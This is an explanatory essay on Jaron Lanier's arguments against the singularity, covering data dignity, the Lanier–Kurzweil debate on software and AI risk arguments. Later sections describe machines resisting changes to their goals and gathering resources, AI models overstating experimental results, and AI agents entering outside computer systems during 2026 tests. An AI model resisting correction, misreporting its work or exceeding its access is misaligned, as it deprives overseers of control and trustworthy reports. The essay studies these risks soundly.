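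These experiments support Lanier's general worry more than his case against the singularity. A machine that was merely good at thinking did not lower people's view of humanity, and a robot with superhuman abilities raised it. A superintelligence would be as extreme a machine as anyone could imagine, so hearing about it might make people feel more distinctively human. But the robot's superhuman abilities were infrared and X-ray vision, and people may react differently to superhuman intelligence.

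The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin also found people emphasising what sets them apart. Their paper, *The AI Effect*, covers five studies with 5,111 participants. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the main experiment, in which about 800 people read an article on either advances in AI or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential 20 attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that machines seem to lack, such as morality, personality and relationships. They did not give lower ratings to logic, language and other abilities that people share with machines, although the researchers had expected them to. Simmons does not report the size of the effect.

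The two sets of findings can both be right, because Santoro and Monin asked which qualities make someone human, while Kim and McGill asked how much of those qualities other people have. A person might, for example, decide that love is essential to humanity and still support putting workers in capsule dormitories.

Lanier's claim also covers how people see themselves, which Kim and McGill left to future research. *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024) reports that treating language models as humanlike enhanced people's perception of their own minds but made other people's minds seem less unique. If that holds, Lanier is wrong about self-image and closer to right about how people regard one another.

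None of these experiments compared believers in the singularity with nonbelievers, and none followed anyone for years. Lanier was describing a culture that forms over decades, which a single online questionnaire cannot reproduce. An article by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology raises the possibility that people will get used to advances in AI and stop revising their idea of what is human.

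### The translators behind the machine

Lanier's economic argument depends less on psychology, and he explained it in "The Myth of AI" using the example of automatic translation. For about three decades, researchers tried and failed to write a compact program that could translate using two dictionaries. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere succeeded by gathering a huge number of translations made by people and having a computer match new text to them, phrase by phrase.

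Such a system constantly needs new examples because slang and current events change every day. According to Lanier, companies were collecting these from millions of translators without their knowledge and without paying them, while the translators' incomes and prospects declined. He rejected the usual comparison with makers of buggy whips, whose trade disappeared along with horse-drawn carriages, because translation software still needs translators. Presenting the software as an independent intelligence makes it easy to forget that they are needed.

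Lanier compared the arrangement to religions in which people laboured for a god and a priestly elite kept the proceeds. He argued that a translator whose work goes to "the AI" is really enriching whoever owns the computers.

Lanier gave no figures for translators' pay, and customers had presumably paid for many of the original translations. His complaint is that nobody pays when those translations are reused as data. It is also doubtful that the belief causes this, since a company has a reason to take data for free if the law allows it, whatever its engineers believe about machine minds. The belief may still make the practice seem natural, because people who think a machine produced something by itself will not ask whom to pay.

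The usual defence is that contributors receive free or cheap services in return. Lanier replied that these are informal benefits, which people can use only as they arrive. A musician who lives from one gig to the next earns nothing on a day when their child is ill, whereas wages, savings and property help people through bad times. This is a strong answer to the claim that free services are enough, but it does not show that people must be paid for their data, since a government could tax the companies and support everyone.

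### Siren servers and small payments

In *Who Owns the Future?*, Lanier extended the argument to networks he called "siren servers". He named them after the sirens of Greek myth, who lured sailors to their deaths, because he thought the networks attract people with bargains that leave them poorer in the long run. His best-known example compares Kodak, which once employed more than 140,000 people, with another photography company, Instagram, which had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars in 2012. Lanier argued that Instagram was valuable because of the millions of people who used it without pay. He also counted some financial firms and insurers as siren servers, which suggests that wealth can be concentrated this way without anyone believing in superintelligence.

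Lanier proposed that networks record where data came from and make a small payment to its source each time the data proves useful. As an invented example, suppose a translation service has revenue of $2 billion a year and pays 30% of it to 20 million contributors. Split equally, that $600 million comes to $30 each. Even if the service paid out all its revenue, each contributor would get only $100. But if half of the $600 million went to 100,000 skilled translators who supply the most important examples, each of them would get $3,000, and the other 19.9 million people would get about $15 each.

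Critics can fairly say that most people would notice no difference. The economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues also found a reason to expect low prices for personal data. In their model, published in *Too Much Data* (2022), one person's data reveals something about others like them, so a platform that already has the data of similar people has little reason to pay much for one more person's.

It is also hard to work out who contributed what. Removing one person's work and measuring how much worse the service becomes can give the wrong answer when contributions overlap. Suppose two translators have supplied the same rendering of a legal term, which earns the service $10. Removing either translator's work makes no difference, so each appears to have contributed nothing, although removing both would cost the service $10. Economists can solve this with the Shapley value, which averages what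 each person adds over every order in which the contributors might have joined. It gives each translator $5. With millions of contributors, nobody could calculate this exactly, because it would mean retraining the model an enormous number of times.

In a 2018 essay for the *Harvard Business Review*, Lanier and Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, proposed organisations that would bargain over data on behalf of many people, somewhat as a trade union does over wages. This is a good reply to the problem of low prices, because a million people who withhold their data together may have a great deal of influence that none of them has alone. The organisations would still need a way to divide the money among their members.

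### Data dignity in the age of language models

Lanier and Weyl call their proposal "data dignity", and language models made it more topical. In "There Is No A.I.", Lanier argued that these models are best understood as social collaboration, in which a program mashes up people's work. NAB Amplify, a trade site for broadcasters, quotes his view that people "can work better under the assumption that there is no such thing as AI". In an interview with UnHerd about the essay, he said he thought people could use the new technologies to destroy themselves. He objected to talk of an alien intelligence because he thought it reduces people's choices and can paralyse them.

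In the essay, Lanier also addressed the difficulty of attribution by suggesting that a system might begin by identifying the few people whose work mattered most to a particular result, and include more people later. In a talk the same year, published as UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), he proposed calculating the relative influence of specific inputs. Rough estimates would be enough to share out some money, as they are for music royalties. But they would also cause disputes, and the many people who contributed only a little would receive nothing at first.

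Boran reported that on the podcast StarTalk in 2026, Lanier compared a language model to a version of Wikipedia whose contributors are much less visible and took part much less willingly. He said that data comes from people and their work, not from angels. He also noted with amusement that chatbots now write fluent defences of data dignity because they were trained on so much writing about it. He considers a universal basic income unstable. In the Foresight Institute's May 2026 podcast *The AI future where humans get paid to be creative*, he hopes instead that people will earn a living from new kinds of creative work that contribute to AI.

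Someone can support data dignity, and so want contributors to be paid, without sharing Lanier's faith that computers belong outside the circle of empathy. In a conversation with Lanier, published in January as Beauty at Work's *The Promise and Peril of AI*, Weyl said he was less focused on the uniqueness of humans and could see value in nature, and potentially in machines. He resists the idea of AI as one all-encompassing thing. Lanier replied that technology makes no sense without a beneficiary, and that when engineers stop insisting on people as the beneficiary, they end up serving the ego of whoever owns the big computer.

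Some money has begun to reach the people behind the data. AI companies pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade examples for their models. News publishers have sold licences for their archives, though the money goes first to the publisher, not the journalist. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a book for a three-year licence allowing a company to train its models on their work.

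In the largest of these deals, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit brought by authors. The settlement is a limited precedent for paying authors for training, because it concerned pirated copies the company had downloaded, and the judge had already ruled that training on books was fair use, which requires no payment. Lanier proposes paying authors according to how much a model draws on their work, and none of these arrangements does that.

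## Whether software could do what singularitarians expected

Lanier also objected on engineering grounds that people who extrapolated from faster computers were forgetting how hard it is to write good programs.

### Fast machines and brittle programs

In 2000, computing was getting about twice as fast for the same price every year and a half. At that rate, it would be about a million times faster in thirty years. Lanier did not think it irrational to wonder whether a machine that fast could do whatever a human brain does, but he saw no matching improvement in software. The industry's great hope at the time was Linux, which he regarded as a renamed version of an operating system he had hated in the 1970s. Programs also grew to use up whatever speed and memory new hardware provided. He admitted that he was "not being entirely fair", since speech recognition and automatic translation had improved.

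Lanier blamed this mostly on what he called brittleness. An overloaded shelf usually sags before it breaks, but a single wrong character can stop a program. Large programs also contain old code written in different contexts, and the pieces are often incompatible in small ways. He thought Moore's law made matters worse because it pushed programmers to rush out new versions instead of making the next programmer's job easier.

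Lanier's example for non-technical readers was a program that indexed the contents of his files so that he could search them. Indexing took about an hour on his laptop from around 1990. His laptop in 2000 was much faster and had much more storage, but he had to leave the same job running overnight.

Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose the number of steps a program needs is the square of the number of files. A thousand files need a million steps, which the old laptop completes in an hour. The new laptop is ten times as fast but holds ten thousand files, which need a hundred million steps. It does a hundred times the work at ten times the speed, so it takes ten hours. If the work had grown only in proportion to the number of files, it would still have taken one hour.

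Good indexing programs do not scale that badly. More of Lanier's wait was probably due to another cause he mentioned: the capacity of hard disks had grown faster than the speed of the connections that carry data off them. If a disk holds fifty times as much and its connection is only five times as fast, reading everything takes ten times as long, however fast the processor is.

Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law could outrun all these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". He left open whether software is inherently unwieldy or is unwieldy only because people make mistakes. He wrote that if the singularitarians' scenarios were at all credible, this was the most important question about the future of humanity.

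Some of his colleagues hoped to get around the problem by letting software evolve. Lanier enjoyed taking part in such research, but said that more than a decade of it had not made software in general any better. He also doubted that a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units that learn from examples, would one day grow large enough to rewrite the operating system it ran on. In every case he knew of, things that could change quickly could change only within narrow limits. Germs, for example, soon adapt to a new drug but would need a very long time to evolve into owls. If hardware kept improving and software did not, he expected "a planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone would be occupied with looking after computers.

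### Kurzweil's trends

Lanier also distrusted the graphs that Kurzweil used to show progress speeding up. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, a postscript to the manifesto, Lanier (2000) asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. A pessimist could plot Sputnik, the Apollo missions, the space shuttle and the then-recent failures on Mars, and predict the end of space exploration. Lanier accepted that exponential growth happens, but thought it was usually local and ended at some limit. Dinosaurs, for example, grew larger for a time, but it would have been wrong to predict that they would grow large enough to reach the moon.

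Kurzweil agreed that every individual technology reaches a limit. Its progress follows an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, climbs steeply and then levels off. As one technology nears its limit, the pressure to find another increases, and the next S-curve begins. Engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes any further and still keep the vacuum, so they turned to transistors, which work differently. Kurzweil counted five such technologies in a century: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected flat chips to reach their limits in ten to fifteen years and three-dimensional circuits to succeed them.

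He thought the dinosaurs were a poor comparison because being bigger doesn't always help an animal, while cheaper computing is always an advantage. In response to the charge that he had chosen his data points selectively, he asked whether Lanier really thought any calculating device from 1901 could outperform one from 2001 for the same price.

This defends the historical trend well, since Kurzweil measured the same thing, computation per dollar, across all five technologies. It is less reassuring about the future, because five successful replacements do not guarantee a sixth. It also does not answer Lanier's main objection, that cheaper calculation does not by itself produce better programs.

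Kurzweil answered that objection separately, inviting Lanier to do a day's work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He argued that programs respond slowly because users keep asking them to do more, and that if people froze their demands, faster hardware would soon remove the delays. In the indexing example, the new laptop would index the original thousand files in six minutes. He also denied that complex software had to be unreliable, citing the programs that land aircraft and monitor patients in intensive care. Speech recognition software with a 1,000-word vocabulary cost $5,000 in 1985 and could not follow continuous speech, but by 2001 a $50 program could follow it and had a vocabulary of 100,000 words.

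Kurzweil had been writing software for forty years and estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years. Teams of three or four people at his companies could do in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier. But by his own figures, computing power per dollar was doubling every year. Over thirty years, those rates would multiply productivity by 32 and computing power per dollar by about a billion. Kurzweil had shown that software was improving, but he had also conceded much of Lanier's point about how far it lagged behind hardware.

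### The brain as a model

Kurzweil's main proposal for closing this gap was to copy the brain's methods region by region, and he complained that Lanier had ignored it. He did not expect ordinary programming to close the gap. He cited Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. Watts's software could pick out one speaker against background noise, which earlier speech recognisers could not do. Kurzweil called it conservative to expect detailed models of all the regions within thirty years.

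Kurzweil also responded to the objection that software is brittle. By his estimate, the human genome contains only about 23 million bytes of useful information once repetitions are removed, less than Microsoft Word. A description of the brain's connections would take about a million times as much, so the genome cannot list them. It sets up processes that begin partly at random and organise themselves as the person grows and learns. Kurzweil thought programmers could do something similar with neural networks and other self-organising methods, whose behaviour can become complex without anyone writing every rule.

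The brain is also relevant to Lanier's worry about algorithms. Its connections work at least ten million times more slowly than electronic circuits, yet people understand speech as they hear it. An efficient way to understand speech must therefore exist, although this does not show how to find it.

Kurzweil thought Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism", in which people absorbed in today's difficulties underestimate how far their field will advance. Kurzweil's example was biochemists in the mid-1980s who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome when they heard of a plan to finish it in fifteen years. At a constant rate the job would take 10,000 years, but if the amount transcribed each year doubles, it takes fourteen.

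Lanier probably gave the best reply to this comparison in "The Myth of AI", although he was not discussing the genome. He said that nobody knew how the brain represents most kinds of thought, and that people cannot tell from their acceleration when they will arrive if they do not know how far they have to go. Biochemists knew roughly how long the genome was, but nobody had a comparable measure of how much of the brain remained to be understood.

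In the postscript, Lanier wrote that Kurzweil expected the singularity about a quarter of the way through the century, which left hardly any time to develop the software that Lanier said was missing. Kurzweil protested about the dates. He had allowed ten years for the software after the hardware he expected in 2020, and at least ten more before the singularity.

### Drones, resources and badly chosen goals

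By 2014 the dispute had turned to whether superintelligent machines would be dangerous. Lanier compared teenagers or terrorists who print killer drones with an AI that takes over the printers and does the same. He said the danger in both cases came from the "actuator", the device that acts on the physical world, and added that no existing algorithm was good enough to run such an attack. In his view, worrying about such an algorithm let technologists avoid the awkward political problem of how to stop people from doing harm with these devices.

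Lanier is right about a weapon that already exists and is easy to use, because controls on the printers would protect people from both teenagers and software. But he makes the two scenarios equivalent by stipulating that the AI does only what the teenagers do. A much more intelligent attacker might find printers that nobody had secured, or invent a weapon that nobody had thought to control.

MIRI makes a similar point when it replies that humans' limbs are not why they rule the planet. Chimpanzees have hands too, and people still decide what happens to the forests chimpanzees live in. In answering Kevin Kelly, MIRI also mentioned Knight Capital, a financial firm that automated trading programs nearly bankrupted faster than any human could react. The example shows that software can do serious damage without a drone. It does not show that intelligence was to blame, since a fairly simple program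 with access to a stock market can lose a fortune.

Lee Smolin had written that the people raising the alarm seemed to offer only a prediction from Moore's law. MIRI replied that its case did not rest on exponential progress. It said that some areas of computing had improved exponentially and others had not, and that most branches of AI had no measure of progress that could be plotted as a curve. The experts in the survey it cited gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024 and a 90% chance by 2070. MIRI did not consider such a machine likely in the next decade or two, but it wanted safety research to begin early because it thought the research would take decades. Slow progress in software would therefore only delay the danger MIRI described.

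Steven Pinker had objected that intelligence is only a means of reaching goals, so a clever machine need not want to conquer anyone. MIRI agreed, and the machine in its example, which calculates digits of pi, takes resources only because they help with the calculation. Kelly had asked what an AI could gain by making itself unalterable. MIRI answered, in effect, that the machine will produce fewer digits if someone later changes its goal. The reasoning is strongest for a machine that pursues a single goal as far as it can. It is harder to apply to one that stops when it has done enough, and MIRI referred readers to Bostrom's book for that objection.

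Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, joined the discussion late with "Of Myths and Moonshine". The title alludes to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed hopes of getting energy from atoms as "the merest moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell took this as a warning against declaring things impossible, not as evidence that AI would be disastrous. He also agreed with the sceptics that many of the arguments for alarm were unconvincing, including crude appeals to Moore's law and stories in which machines spontaneously become conscious and evil. The idea Lanier attacked in his op-ed, of the internet waking up, is a story of this kind, so Russell was not defending it.

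Russell was worried about machines that are very good at making decisions. His central argument, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, is that the goal people give such a machine may not match human values, which are hard to specify. He also argued that a capable machine will try to keep running and gather resources to carry out its task. In mathematical terms, he wrote, if a system controls *n* variables but its goal depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values.

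For example, suppose a program divides 100 units of water between a farm and a river, and its goal counts only the harvest. If every extra unit improves the harvest, the program will send all 100 to the farm and leave the river dry. The designers could require it to leave 30 units in the river, but it might then drain the groundwater, which they forgot to mention. A more capable program would exploit such omissions more thoroughly. As Russell wrote in another piece for Edge, "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions".

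He also answered the drone argument by saying that a machine on the internet would already have access to billions of screens and much of the world's infrastructure. He wanted AI researchers to treat matching machines' goals to human values as part of building them, as fusion researchers treat containment as part of their work. He did not ask for regulation of basic research.

### The evidence of 2026

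Lanier wrote in 2000 that computers would not become superintelligent engineers if the previous half century of software was a guide to the next. About half of that second half century has passed, and earlier software has turned out to be a poor guide. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, were speeding up the company's own research. In October 2026, the agents completed an estimated 46% of their assigned two-to-four-hour tasks without help, as measured by the time a person would need, up from 23% in March.

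Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. OpenAI said that humans were still central to AI development. The 46% applies only to tasks that people chose to hand over, so it is not the share of the company's research that AI can do.

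These results refute Lanier's expectation that software would stay mediocre, and his description of AI as an intellectual mistake. His claim that humans had given "absolutely no evidence" of being able to write software that designs its successor was reasonable in 2000 but is no longer true as worded. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) describes leading companies using each generation of AI systems to help build the next. The Decoder reported that one OpenAI model had carried out the later stages of a smaller model's training from fairly vague instructions. But in June 2026 Anthropic said that no AI system had yet designed its own successor without human help, though it warned that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

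In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested something close to the ability that Lanier thought was missing: whether AI models could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI models ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best of them achieved 15% of the improvement that the human technique had produced. The models also overstated their results. The test shows that completing many research tasks is different from having a good new idea, but not how long the limitation will last, because it covered only one technique and newer models that already knew of that technique did better.

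Several of Lanier's narrower claims still hold. Better hardware was not enough, and researchers did need new ideas to make use of it. The computation a task requires can also still grow much faster than the size of its input. In the standard design of a language model, the program compares each word with every earlier word, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Companies handle this by using enormous amounts of computing, and engineers look for approximations that need less.

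Lanier complained that software "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics". Language models are statistical and much less brittle. A spelling mistake that would stop an ordinary program rarely stops them, but they can produce a fluent answer that is wrong or, as in Owen and Bye's experiment, a report that exaggerates what they achieved.

Lanier's drone argument has held up less well. During tests in 2026, AI agents entered outside computer systems using only software and a network connection, so it is no longer safe to treat the AI as a minor part of the danger. His statement that no algorithm was good enough to direct an attack was explicitly about 2014. MIRI had expected human-level AI later than most leading researchers did, and its caution about dates now looks excessive.

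Kurzweil's general forecast has held up better than his proposed route. Computing kept getting cheaper, and machines gained many of the abilities he expected, several years before his date of 2030 for the software. His 2020 forecast for hardware is harder to judge because, as Lanier pointed out in 2000, nobody knew how to measure a brain against a computer. But companies built language models without first modelling the brain's several hundred regions. They used neural networks, which are loosely based on biology and learn to predict text by adjusting billions of numbers. Kurzweil had said that copying the brain was not the only route, and he had named neural networks as a way to get complex behaviour without brittle rules. However, he planned to use them alongside detailed models of the brain, while the machines of 2026 learned mainly from what people had written.
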